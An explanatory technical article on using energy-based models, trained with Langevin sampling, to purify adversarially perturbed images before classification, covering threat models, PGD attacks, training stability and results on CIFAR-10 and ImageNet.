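# Energy-based models as adversarial purifiers

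## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of cleaning an image first

Adversarial purification protects an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture a label such as "cat" or "truck", from pictures that somebody has altered to get a wrong label. A purifier processes every incoming picture and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier itself does not change. One kind of model that can serve as a purifier is an energy-based model, a neural network that returns a single number for an image, low when the image resembles the natural photographs used to train the network and high when it does not. Adjusting an altered picture slightly to lower this number should bring it closer to ordinary photographs and, ideally, remove the alteration.

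Whether all does go well depends on who made the alteration and what that person knew about the defence.

### What a classifier computes

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide these by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Research on purification often uses two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, which makes a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,431,167 annotated images in the 2012 competition set, which covers 1,000 categories of object.

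The classifier, f, takes such a list x and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. Logits can take any value, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck" become probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%.

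A loss function, L, measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss in this example is about 0.33. If the "dog" logit then rises from 3 to 4.5, the probability of "cat" drops to 37%, the loss rises to 0.98 and the label changes to "dog". Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to raise the loss.

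### Changes too small to notice

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such a change for every network they studied and every image they tried. The altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye but received different labels. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

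How a perturbation is chosen matters more than how large it is. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to handwritten digits until the digits were hardly readable, and a classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Perturbations computed for the particular classifier under attack, with roughly one-sixteenth the standard deviation of that noise, reduced its accuracy to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain adversarial perturbations using a weighted sum. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then raises the sum, for a total increase of ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. For a CIFAR-10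 image, with weights of about 0.01 and changes of about 0.03, the increase is nearly 1, enough to reorder close logits. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 55 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same effect to occur. In their experiment, a perturbation about as large as the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record changed the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph.

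### How large 8/255 is

An attacker with no limits could replace the cat in the image with a truck, and "truck" would then be the correct label. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make. They measure the size of a change in two main ways.

Under an l-infinity budget, every colour value in an image may change, but none by more than ε. The standard budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a value stored as 120 on the 0 to 255 scale can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) describes perturbations of this size, about 3% of the scale, as barely perceptible on CIFAR-10 images.

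An l2 budget instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. This lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps out of 255, or change a single value by half its full range. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every value has an l2 size of about 1.7, so the two budgets permit quite different images, and a defence can do well under one and badly under the other.

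These figures are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, adopted 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, because changes this small should not change an image's true label. Real attackers may have no reason to stay within these limits. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that shop from screenshots of web pages, also tests perturbations of 64/255, which are plainly visible but leave the product recognisable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) accepts that such small budgets match real threats poorly, but defends them as a minimum because a classifier that cannot withstand small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

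### What the attacker knows

A threat model is the set of assumptions under which a defence is supposed to hold, including the attacker's budget and aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Most evaluations of purifiers use untargeted attacks, which are easier to carry out and so harder to defend against.

Most of the trouble comes from assumptions about what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture and every weight, and for a purified classifier that includes the purifier. Many published tests have used a weaker attacker, who has the classifier, computes a perturbation against it alone and does not know that a purifier will process the image first. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying that attacker, and call resistance to such attacks a bare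 minimum that is no evidence of resistance to stronger ones. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works, because methods leak. A defender may still keep a small secret that is easy to replace, as a cryptographer keeps a key. Random numbers newly drawn for each image qualify, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from. This matters for energy-based purifiers, which add random noise at every step.

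Lin and colleagues point out that anyone who supplies content to a web page can compute a perturbation on the openly published model behind a shopping agent without knowing what cleaning the agent's operator has added. Their main tests assume this attacker, whom they call grey-box. Such attackers surely exist, and stopping them has some value. But an operator cannot count on the purifier staying secret, so the right test of whether purification works as a method is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, including the purifier. Lin and colleagues run adaptive attacks too.

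Keeping the classifier secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker can compute perturbations on a substitute network and use them against the secret one. Szegedy and colleagues found that many perturbations computed for one network also caused errors in networks with different settings, and even in networks trained on separate images.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original image and repeats one update:

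xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇L(f(xᵢ), y) ) )

Here xᵢ is the current altered image, y is the correct label and α is the step size. We calculate the innermost expression first and work outward.

1. Run the classifier on xᵢ and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇L. This gives one number per colour value: positive if brightening that value would raise the loss, negative if darkening it would.
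3. Keep only the signs, and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. Small gradients get the same step as large ones, because an l-infinity budget charges nothing extra for moving every value.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. This is the job of Π. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original returns to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to that limit.

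With a budget of eight levels and a step size of two, the colour value stored as 120 can rise to at most 128. If earlier updates have brought it to 127 and the gradient is positive, the next update moves it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. For an l2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its l2 norm exceeds the budget. The "descent" in the method's name is a little misleading, since the attacker climbs the loss (or descends its negative).

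Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced a fast attack that takes a single step of full size ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the repeated version the benchmark in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attacker using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from plain classifiers, whose gradients are easy to compute. With a purifier in front, the gradient has to pass back through every cleaning step, and an attacker who computes it badly will miss some adversarial perturbations.

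### Natural and robust accuracy

A defended classifier's natural accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly when nobody has attacked them. A defence can lower it, for instance by blurring away the detail that separates a cat from a dog.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under attack. In the strict definition, which Croce and colleagues give, an image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly for every perturbation within the budget. Checking every perturbation is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still labeled correctly. A successful perturbation proves that an image is vulnerable, but the attack may miss perturbations that would work, so the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better attack can lower this figure but never raise it, so the figure means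 little without the attack and budget that produced it.

Croce and colleagues barred some defences from their leaderboard because of this problem, including classifiers with random behaviour and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each image. They argued that such defences often make the usual attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. Energy-based purifiers clearly break the rule on randomness, and they also clean each image in a long loop of gradient steps. They therefore have no standard test, and each published figure depends on how well the researchers attacked their own or someone else's defence.

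### Retraining the classifier or cleaning the image

The most heavily studied defence is adversarial training: attack the classifier while it is still learning, and train it on the attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers,

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each batch of images. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on whatever the attack produced.

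Adversarial training works, but with ten steps of PGD, every weight update requires ten extra gradient computations. It also tends to lower accuracy on unattacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 CIFAR-10 classifiers built to resist 8/255 perturbations with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design, and found the robust classifiers 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average on these images. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, note that training against one type of perturbation doesn't guarantee protection against others and sometimes leaves the classifier more exposed to them. Finally, protecting a classifier already in use requires retraining it.

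A purifier is a procedure T that is meant to remove any adversarial perturbation from an image x before classification. The classifier f is unchanged, but the label comes from f(T(x)) instead of f(x). Song and colleagues reasoned that a classifier trained on natural photographs is reliable on similar images. They found that adversarial images mostly lie where a model of natural images assigns low probability, even though they look normal to a person. It should therefore be possible to search near the attacked image for a more probable one and classify that instead. A short search may leave the perturbation in place, while a long one may change what the image shows. The purifier doesn't have to recover the original image exactly, as long as the classifier labels the result correctly.

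However, Song and colleagues also observed that random noise makes an image improbable but reduces accuracy far less than an adversarial perturbation does. Low probability is therefore a sign that an image has been disturbed, but not proof of an attack. A purifier that raises an image's probability will remove harmless irregularities along with harmful ones, and perhaps some genuine detail.

Nie, Guo and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, stress that the purifying model is trained separately from both the classifier and any attack, so it can be added to existing classifiers and might handle unforeseen perturbations. One good model of street photographs could in principle protect every classifier that works on street photographs. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, designed the leading energy-based defence on CIFAR-10 specifically for classifiers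 with no resistance of their own. The drawback is extra work each time the classifier is used, because every image must be cleaned, whether or not it has been attacked.

But a purifier followed by a classifier is itself a classifier. An attacker who has both can look for a perturbation that survives the cleaning, or one that the cleaning turns into the wrong class. The designers did not train T against a particular attack, but that doesn't limit what attackers can do once they have a copy of it. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) recount in *PurSAMERE* that several early purifiers, including PixelDefend, lost much of their accuracy to such attacks. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) therefore insist, in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, that a white-box test cover the complete randomised cleaning process as well as the classifier. The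 case for energy-based purification depends on whether a model of natural images can undo a perturbation made by someone who knows the model.

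## Training an energy function whose samples stay realistic

An energy-based model (EBM) turns the number that its network, usually a convolutional one, returns for an image x into a probability density. That number is called the energy, U(x), and the density is

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

The exponential is always positive and grows as the energy falls, so lower energy means higher probability. An image with energy 2 lower than another's is e² (about 7.4) times as probable. Z is the integral of exp(−U(x)) over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the total probability equal 1.

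Nobody can compute Z for a network of useful size. Even if every value in a CIFAR-10 image could only be 0 or 1, Z would be a sum of 2^3072 terms, a number with 925 digits. Energy-based purification is possible only because cleaning an image does not require Z. Taking logarithms gives

log p(x) = −U(x) − log Z

Z is a total over all images, so it has the same value whichever image x happens to be, and its gradient with respect to x is zero. What remains is

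∇ₓ log p(x) = −∇ₓ U(x)

This gradient of the log density, called the score, gives the direction in which to change each colour value to make the image more probable. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, like computing the classifier gradient in a PGD attack.

### Lowering the energy of photographs

Training is harder, because Z does change when the network's weights θ change. Maximum-likelihood training looks for the weights that make the training photographs as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log p(x) over them:

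L(θ) = E_data[ U(x) ] + log Z(θ)

Here E_data is the average over photographs. The first term is easy to differentiate. For the second, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, use a standard identity:

∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ −∇U(x) · exp(−U(x)) dx = −E_model[ ∇U(x) ]

All the gradients in this line are with respect to θ. The factor exp(−U(x))/Z inside the integral is p(x) itself, so the integral is an average over images that follow the model's own distribution. The full gradient is therefore

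∇L = E_data[ ∇U(x) ] − E_model[ ∇U(x) ]

In practice, training estimates the first average from a batch of photographs and the second from a batch of images sampled from the model. Gradient descent then lowers the energy of the photographs and raises the energy of the samples.

Suppose that only two images, A and B, are possible, that A makes up three quarters of the training set, and that both have an energy of 0. The model then gives each a probability of one half. The loss gradient with respect to A's energy is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, so the update lowers that energy. For B it is 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4, so the update raises it. The updates stop once A's energy is about 1.1 below B's, because A is then e^1.1 ≈ 3 times as probable as B, as in the data. Without samples from the model, the network could keep reducing its loss by lowering the energy of every image, photograph or not.

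### Sampling with Langevin steps

The remaining problem is to obtain samples from the model. Most researchers use Langevin sampling, which repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) ∇ₓU(xₖ) + τ ξₖ

where τ is the step size and ξₖ is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 for every colour value. The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy. The noise keeps it from settling at the nearest minimum, so that it visits images roughly in proportion to their probability. With a small enough τ and enough steps, the result is a sample from p(x), wherever the sequence started. A sequence of such steps is a Markov chain, and the general method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. A purifier runs the same update, starting from the image that it has to clean.

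With τ = 0.01, each step multiplies the gradient by only 0.00005 but adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise partly cancels over time, so on its own it would move a pixel value by about 0.1 in 100 steps and 0.4 in 1,500, which would ruin a picture. An image stays recognisable over a long run only if the energy gradient steadily counters the noise without overpowering it.

Langevin chains can need a very large number of steps because they move slowly between groups of images separated by high-energy regions. Nijkamp and colleagues found that a chain started from pure noise needed about 20,000 steps at every weight update to train a model properly, and training takes on the order of 100,000 updates.

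### A bank of persistent samples

The usual way to save sampling steps is to reuse earlier samples. The researcher stores a bank of images and, at each weight update, takes a batch from it, applies perhaps 100 Langevin steps, uses the results as the model's samples and returns them to the bank. The weights change little between updates, so a sample from the old model is a good starting point for the new one. Nijkamp and colleagues kept 10,000 images, initially pure noise, and moved 100 of them at each update, so each image was moved about once every 100 updates. They cut the sampling run from 20,000 steps to 500.

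If a persistent image develops a defect, such as a blue tinge, the defect may last for many updates. Researchers therefore often restart some of the images from fresh noise, commonly 5% of those they have just moved. But each batch then contains both half-formed, high-energy images and realistic, low-energy ones, which makes the gradient more variable and can destabilise training (Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, *EBM Life Cycle*, 2022).

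Restarting from noise also changes what the network learns. In *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models*, Zhang, Tan and Ou (2023) compared training with banks that were occasionally restarted from noise and banks that were not. Models trained with restarts could generate realistic images from noise, but long sampling runs that began at real photographs did not stay realistic. Models trained without restarts stayed realistic in long runs from photographs but could not generate realistic images from noise. A purifier starts from a photograph, or something very close to one, so it needs the long-run stability that was lost when training used noise restarts.

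### Realistic after 100 steps, oversaturated after thousands

Most EBMs can't keep samples realistic over long sampling runs. Nijkamp and colleagues took models that produced realistic images after about 100 Langevin steps and kept sampling. In every earlier model they examined, the images became oversaturated and their energy fell far below that of any photograph. Such a model therefore assigns its highest probability to images that look nothing like the training set.

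Nijkamp and colleagues call training convergent if, after an initial period, the samples used in each update approximately follow the model's own distribution, and non-convergent otherwise. A non-convergent model can still generate excellent images. A companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), uses the short sampling run as the generator and does not treat the energy function as a description of the data. A purifier needs longer runs. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill and colleagues found that runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, and they settled on 1,500. By that point, a non-convergent model has oversaturated the image, and an ordinary classifier can no longer label it.

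Each training update depends on the difference in energy between the samples and the photographs. If the samples have higher energy, the update tends to steepen the energy gradients, so the next samples descend faster. If the samples have lower energy, the update tends to flatten the gradients. Training therefore swings between these two states and remains stable, whether or not the samples have converged.

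This leaves the network an easy way to satisfy the training objective. When chains start from noise and the Langevin noise is weak, training adjusts the network's gradients so that a chain goes from a noise image to a photograph in exactly the allowed number of steps. Nijkamp and colleagues found that these paths were nearly straight lines. Allowing twice as many steps did not help, because the gradients became half as strong. If a chain reaches a realistic image at step 100, the energy still slopes downward from there, so the chain keeps descending if sampling continues.

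*EBM Life Cycle* points out that a model can score well on photographs even if it places almost all its probability on unrealistic images. If only 1% of the probability followed the true distribution, the log likelihood of each photograph would fall by at most log 100, or about 4.6, which is tiny for an image with thousands of values. Long sampling runs would still end in the unrealistic images that held the other 99%. The paper also reports oversaturation after 100,000 steps in GLOW, a different type of model whose normalising constant Z is known exactly by design, so the difficulty of computing Z is not the whole explanation.

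Training with short chains remains common. *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) uses a bank, 100 Langevin steps and the Adam optimiser, and reports unstable training on high-dimensional data. To fix this for one set of images, it adds a small denoising loss, which trains the energy gradient directly to remove noise from photographs. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) repeats the finding that models trained with short, periodically restarted chains do not reach the data distribution in long runs.

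The best recent image generator of this type also works well only over a short range of sampling steps. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) trained an EBM on compressed ImageNet images, using 40-step sampling chains. It measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; a lower FID means a closer match. The best FID, 3.82, came at 60 steps. By 120 steps the images were sharper and more typical of their class, but less varied, and the FID was worse. This fault is milder than oversaturation, but it appeared in less than a tenth of the steps the CIFAR-10 purifier uses.

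### Switching from Adam to SGD

Nijkamp and colleagues trained convergent models, but the Langevin noise had to be strong enough to affect the network's training. A step size of about 0.015 worked for 32 by 32 images with values from −1 to 1. They also had to replace Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, because it "appears to interfere" with convergence. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead, which moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. But SGD is slow to learn realistic images.

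Hill and colleagues combined the two optimisers in *Stochastic Security*. Their procedure for CIFAR-10 has 150,000 weight updates:

1. Fill a bank with as many images of uniform noise as there are training photographs, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10.
2. At each update, draw a batch of photographs and add slight Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02.
3. Draw a batch from the bank, apply 100 Langevin steps with τ = 0.01 and put the results back. Never restart an image.
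4. Lower the energy of the photographs and raise that of the samples. Use Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the first 50,000 updates and SGD with a learning rate of 0.00005 for the rest.

After the Adam phase, 100-step samples look realistic, but long-run samples look terrible. During the SGD phase, the 100-step samples hardly change, while the long-run samples gradually start to resemble them. Hill and colleagues report using 20% of the computation of the earlier method, which fits the reduction from 500 Langevin steps to 100.

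A slow second phase helps because it lets training correct oversaturation that develops over long sampling runs. Each image in the bank takes 100 steps every time it is used. If the weights barely change between uses, then after 20 uses the image has in effect taken 2,000 steps under a single model. If those steps have oversaturated it, the next update that includes it raises the energy of images like it. Long runs therefore shape the weights even though no single update requires more than 100 steps. This correction fails during the Adam phase because the model changes noticeably between one set of 100 steps and the next.

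To test whether convergence mattered, Hill and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but with Adam throughout. They then started long sampling runs of both models from training photographs. The FID of the convergent model's images stayed fairly low, while the Adam-only model's rose quickly. As a purifier, the Adam-only model lost so much accuracy on unattacked images that it could not have been robust either. Other researchers had tried two older EBMs as purifiers, one of them built from a classifier. Both also oversaturate images in long runs, and Hill and colleagues suspect that this is why these EBMs protected so poorly.

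An energy function can be wrong in places even when long runs are stable. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with a persistent bank on single numbers instead of images, 750 of them clustered around −2 and 250 around 2. Long runs from the data stayed in place and kept the 3:1 ratio. But the model gave the region around −2 a higher energy than the region around 2, even though the region around −2 held three times as much data. In other training runs the order was reversed. Because samples never crossed from one cluster to the other, training gave the energy function the right shape within each cluster but left the relative energy of the two clusters arbitrary.

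This may matter less for purification. A purified image of a cat should still show a cat, so a purifier depends mainly on the shape of the energy function around the incoming image. It still makes low energy weak evidence that an image is ordinary, since the images being compared may lie in separate valleys whose depths are unrelated.

### Stability for only as long as the defence needs

The model in *Stochastic Security* keeps images realistic for 100,000 sampling steps or more, but the defence uses fewer than 2,000. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues therefore train a purifier only for mid-run sampling, of 1,000 to 3,000 steps, and accept that images may deteriorate afterwards. They distinguish this from short-run sampling, of roughly 20 to 200 steps, which suits image generation, and long-run sampling, of 50,000 or more, which is used to estimate a true density.

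The method again uses a bank and 100 Langevin steps per update, but it restarts images from a generator, a separate network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. The generator is already trained, and its weights stay fixed. After each update, every image that has just moved has a probability

p = K / K_def

of giving up its place to a new picture from the generator. K is the number of steps per update and K_def the number that the defence needs. With K = 100 and K_def = 2,000, p is 0.05. An image then lasts for 20 turns on average, or 2,000 steps.

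The length varies widely around this average. With p = 0.05, about 36% of images run for more than 2,000 steps before a restart, but only 0.6% run for more than 10,000. Training therefore often corrects the energy function for faults that appear within a few thousand steps, but almost never for faults that appear later. The published settings for CIFAR-10 list a restart probability of 0.025 rather than 0.05, which doubles the average to 4,000 steps and lets training correct more of the later faults.

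Restarts alone are not enough. With a bank of 10,000 images and batches of 100, the sizes Nijkamp and colleagues used, 20 turns are spread over about 2,000 weight updates. If the weights change much in that time, the path does not show how any one model behaves. Hill and colleagues therefore lower the learning rate in stages, which is called annealing. It starts at 10⁻⁴, drops to 10⁻⁵ after 50,000 updates, and then falls tenfold every 25,000 updates, reaching 10⁻⁸ for the last 25,000 of 150,000. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 training without annealing, images no longer stayed realistic for 1,500 steps.

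Training used Adam throughout. This suggests that switching to SGD in the earlier method helped mainly because it made the weights change more slowly, and that Adam itself was not the problem. However, the restarts also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect.

The trained energy function is a less accurate probability model than the name "energy-based model" implies. A freshly restarted image is not a sample from p(x), so the updates no longer follow the likelihood gradient exactly, and the lowest energies are still at unrealistic images. Training does shape the gradients near natural images so that they keep an image there for a few thousand sampling steps.

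Hill and colleagues also tried to learn a true density with restarts. They kept new images in a separate bank and didn't use them to update the weights until each had gone through at least 50,000 sampling steps. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 49.2 after 100,000 steps and 51.7 after a million, so the images were very stable but of mediocre quality. On ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the FID was around 80.

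### Why restarts make ImageNet feasible

A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, and ImageNet covers 1,000 categories instead of ten. A bank without restarts has to represent all this variety with the same images throughout training. Langevin chains rarely cross from one kind of image to another, so a bank of 10,000 would supply about ten images per category, and those images would slowly degrade. Hill and colleagues report that learning a meaningful model this way is very difficult.

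Enlarging the bank to match the training set, as *Stochastic Security* did for CIFAR-10, would not solve the problem. If the bank held a million images and each batch 100, each image would be drawn once every 10,000 updates, or 15 times during training, and would get 1,500 Langevin steps in total. That is far fewer than the 20,000 that Nijkamp and colleagues needed to turn noise into a converged sample on much smaller images. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images in the bank and the same batch size, each image would get 30,000 steps.

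Restarting from a generator keeps changing the bank's contents, so the bank can be small. Hill and colleagues used 10,000 images for ImageNet and a restart probability of 0.05. At 100 images per batch, this would bring in five new images per update and 750,000 over the whole training. The new images already look realistic and have roughly the right energy, so they do not destabilise training as noise does, and no Langevin steps are needed to form them from scratch. Hill and colleagues used BigGAN, a well-known ImageNet image generator, but found that restarting from training photographs also works, so the method doesn't depend on having a good generator for the subject.

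The lower target also helps, because keeping a detailed picture intact for 2,000 steps is much easier than making it stable indefinitely. The density experiment used images reduced to 64 by 64, which shows that the stricter goal is still far from being met for full-size ImageNet pictures.

Hill and colleagues trained the ImageNet purifier for sampling runs averaging 2,000 steps but cleaned images with only 200, at τ = 0.02, twice the CIFAR-10 step size. They define 200 steps as the upper end of short-run sampling, and chose this length because it preserved accuracy on unattacked images while still giving some robustness. Their work is good evidence that an EBM can be trained for purification at this resolution, but not that the model can keep ImageNet pictures classifiable for the 1,500 steps or more that the CIFAR-10 defence relies on.

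## How Langevin sampling removes a perturbation and keeps the class

Suppose an attacker has changed every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, so that the classifier labels it "dog". The attacker computed this perturbation using only the classifier. The purifier from *Stochastic Security* starts from the attacked image and applies 1,500 Langevin steps with τ = 0.01.

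After ten steps, the accumulated noise is as large as the perturbation, but the classifier almost certainly still labels the image "dog". When Hill and colleagues cleaned attacked test images with ten steps, the classifier labelled only 0.01% of them correctly. The perturbation still fools the classifier because the effects of the random noise mostly cancel, as in the weighted-sum example.

Over the full 1,500 steps, the energy gradient keeps the noise from ruining the picture. The result usually still shows a cat, with slightly different details, and the classifier usually labels it correctly. In the same test, 1,500 steps raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 78.9% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 95.3% to 84.1%, so the cleaning causes the classifier to mislabel about one in nine of the unattacked images.

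### Forgetting the perturbation but not the cat

The defence works only if sampling removes the perturbation but preserves the image's class. A chain that ran long enough to sample from p(x) would erase both. If it started at an image of a cat, it would be as likely to end at a truck as a chain that started anywhere else.

Purification is possible because chains approach this state very slowly. A chain thoroughly explores the images similar to its starting point long before it has visited every kind of image. This tendency to stay in one region for a long time before leaving is called metastability. Researchers who use sampling to estimate a density usually regard it as a nuisance, but Hill and colleagues rely on it in *Stochastic Security*. The chain should run long enough that its position no longer depends on where in the region it started, but not so long that it leaves the region.

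This works only if the regions match the classes. The energy-based model is trained without labels, so nothing in its training prevents a region from containing both cats and dogs. Hill and colleagues report that regions and classes match without special training, provided that the model's samples stay realistic over long runs. Their main evidence is the 84.1% natural accuracy, which is good evidence that most images stay in their class but doesn't show whether the others changed class or only lost detail that the classifier needed.

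In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2019) warned that when two classes lie close together, ordinary sampling can carry an image from one into the other, and they showed this happening to a handwritten digit. To prevent this, their Langevin defence follows the gradient of the density for each class, weighted by how probable that class is for the current image. The defence worked well on digits, but on CIFAR-10 an ordinary classifier using it kept only 0.48% accuracy against PGD perturbations of up to eight levels out of 255.

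### A valley with curvature h

A simple energy function shows how the same sampling run can erase one change and preserve another. Consider a single direction in the space of images, such as "make the whole picture brighter", and let x be the image's position along it. Suppose the energy is a quadratic valley,

U(x) = ½ h x²

where the curvature h measures how steep the sides are. The gradient is hx, so one Langevin step with τ = 0.01 gives

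xₖ₊₁ = (1 − 0.00005h) xₖ + 0.01 ξₖ

Now run the purifier twice with the same random numbers, once from the original image and once from the attacked one. The noise terms are identical and cancel when we subtract one run from the other. If the perturbation initially has size δ in this direction, the difference after k steps is

(1 − 0.00005h)ᵏ δ

Each step therefore multiplies the perturbation by the same factor, and everything depends on the curvature.

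| Curvature h | Factor per step | Fraction left after 100 steps | Fraction left after 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 25 | 0.99875 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.0005 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Sampling removes changes in steep directions but largely keeps those in flat ones. At h = 400, the perturbation halves about every 34 steps, and only about 7 parts in 10¹⁴ remain at the end. At h = 1, halving it would take almost 14,000 steps, so about 93% remains.

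The curvature also determines how much images vary under the model. With this energy, samples have a standard deviation of 1/√h, which is 1 when h = 1 and 0.05 when h = 400. The energy of a well-trained model should therefore be flat in directions where photographs differ a lot, such as overall brightness, and steep in directions where they hardly differ, such as a faint checkerboard over the whole image. The purifier removes the perturbation and keeps the features that make a picture a cat if the perturbation lies mostly in steep directions and those features lie mostly in flat ones.

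An attacker who knows the energy function can try to put the perturbation in flat directions. If a full-budget perturbation, with an l2 size of about 1.7, lay entirely in a direction with h = 1, about 1.6 would remain after 1,500 steps. Noise would add a random shift of only about 0.4 in that direction, too little to hide the perturbation. The quadratic example doesn't show whether such a perturbation can also fool the classifier, because that depends on the classifier.

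The image stays a cat because a pass separates the cat valley from a second valley for dogs, and only random noise can push the chain uphill. Under a standard approximation by the physicist Hendrik Kramers, the average time to cross grows exponentially with the height of the pass. If the curvature has size 400 at the valley floor and at the top of the pass, and the pass is 10 units of energy high, the chain needs about 7 million steps on average to cross. If the pass is only 2 units high, it needs about 2,300, and many images would change class during purification.

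Real energy functions are more complicated than this. The network in *Stochastic Security* uses the Leaky ReLU activation, which is made of two straight lines. Du and colleagues point out that its second derivative is zero, so the network's energy gradient is constant within each of a huge number of small regions and changes only at their boundaries. Because the curvature is zero almost everywhere, h can at best describe the average change in slope as noise moves the image across many boundaries. Du and colleagues also trained a version with a smooth activation. It had a natural accuracy of 84.5% after purification on their test images, so purification does not seem to depend on the sharp corners.

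### How many steps the defence needs

In *Stochastic Security*, Hill and colleagues measured how accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the number of Langevin steps. For each number of steps, they recorded natural accuracy and accuracy under an adaptive attack that uses approximate gradients, both on 1,000 test images. To save time, they averaged over only seven purifier runs at each attack update, so these robust accuracies are slightly higher than those from the full attack.

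With up to 100 Langevin steps, the defence gave almost no robustness. With more steps, robust accuracy climbed gradually and levelled off near 2,000, while natural accuracy fell. The defence uses 1,500 steps as a compromise between robust accuracy, natural accuracy and running time. Cleaning a batch of 100 images takes about 13 seconds on one consumer graphics card, even though the energy network is small, with fewer than 700,000 weights.

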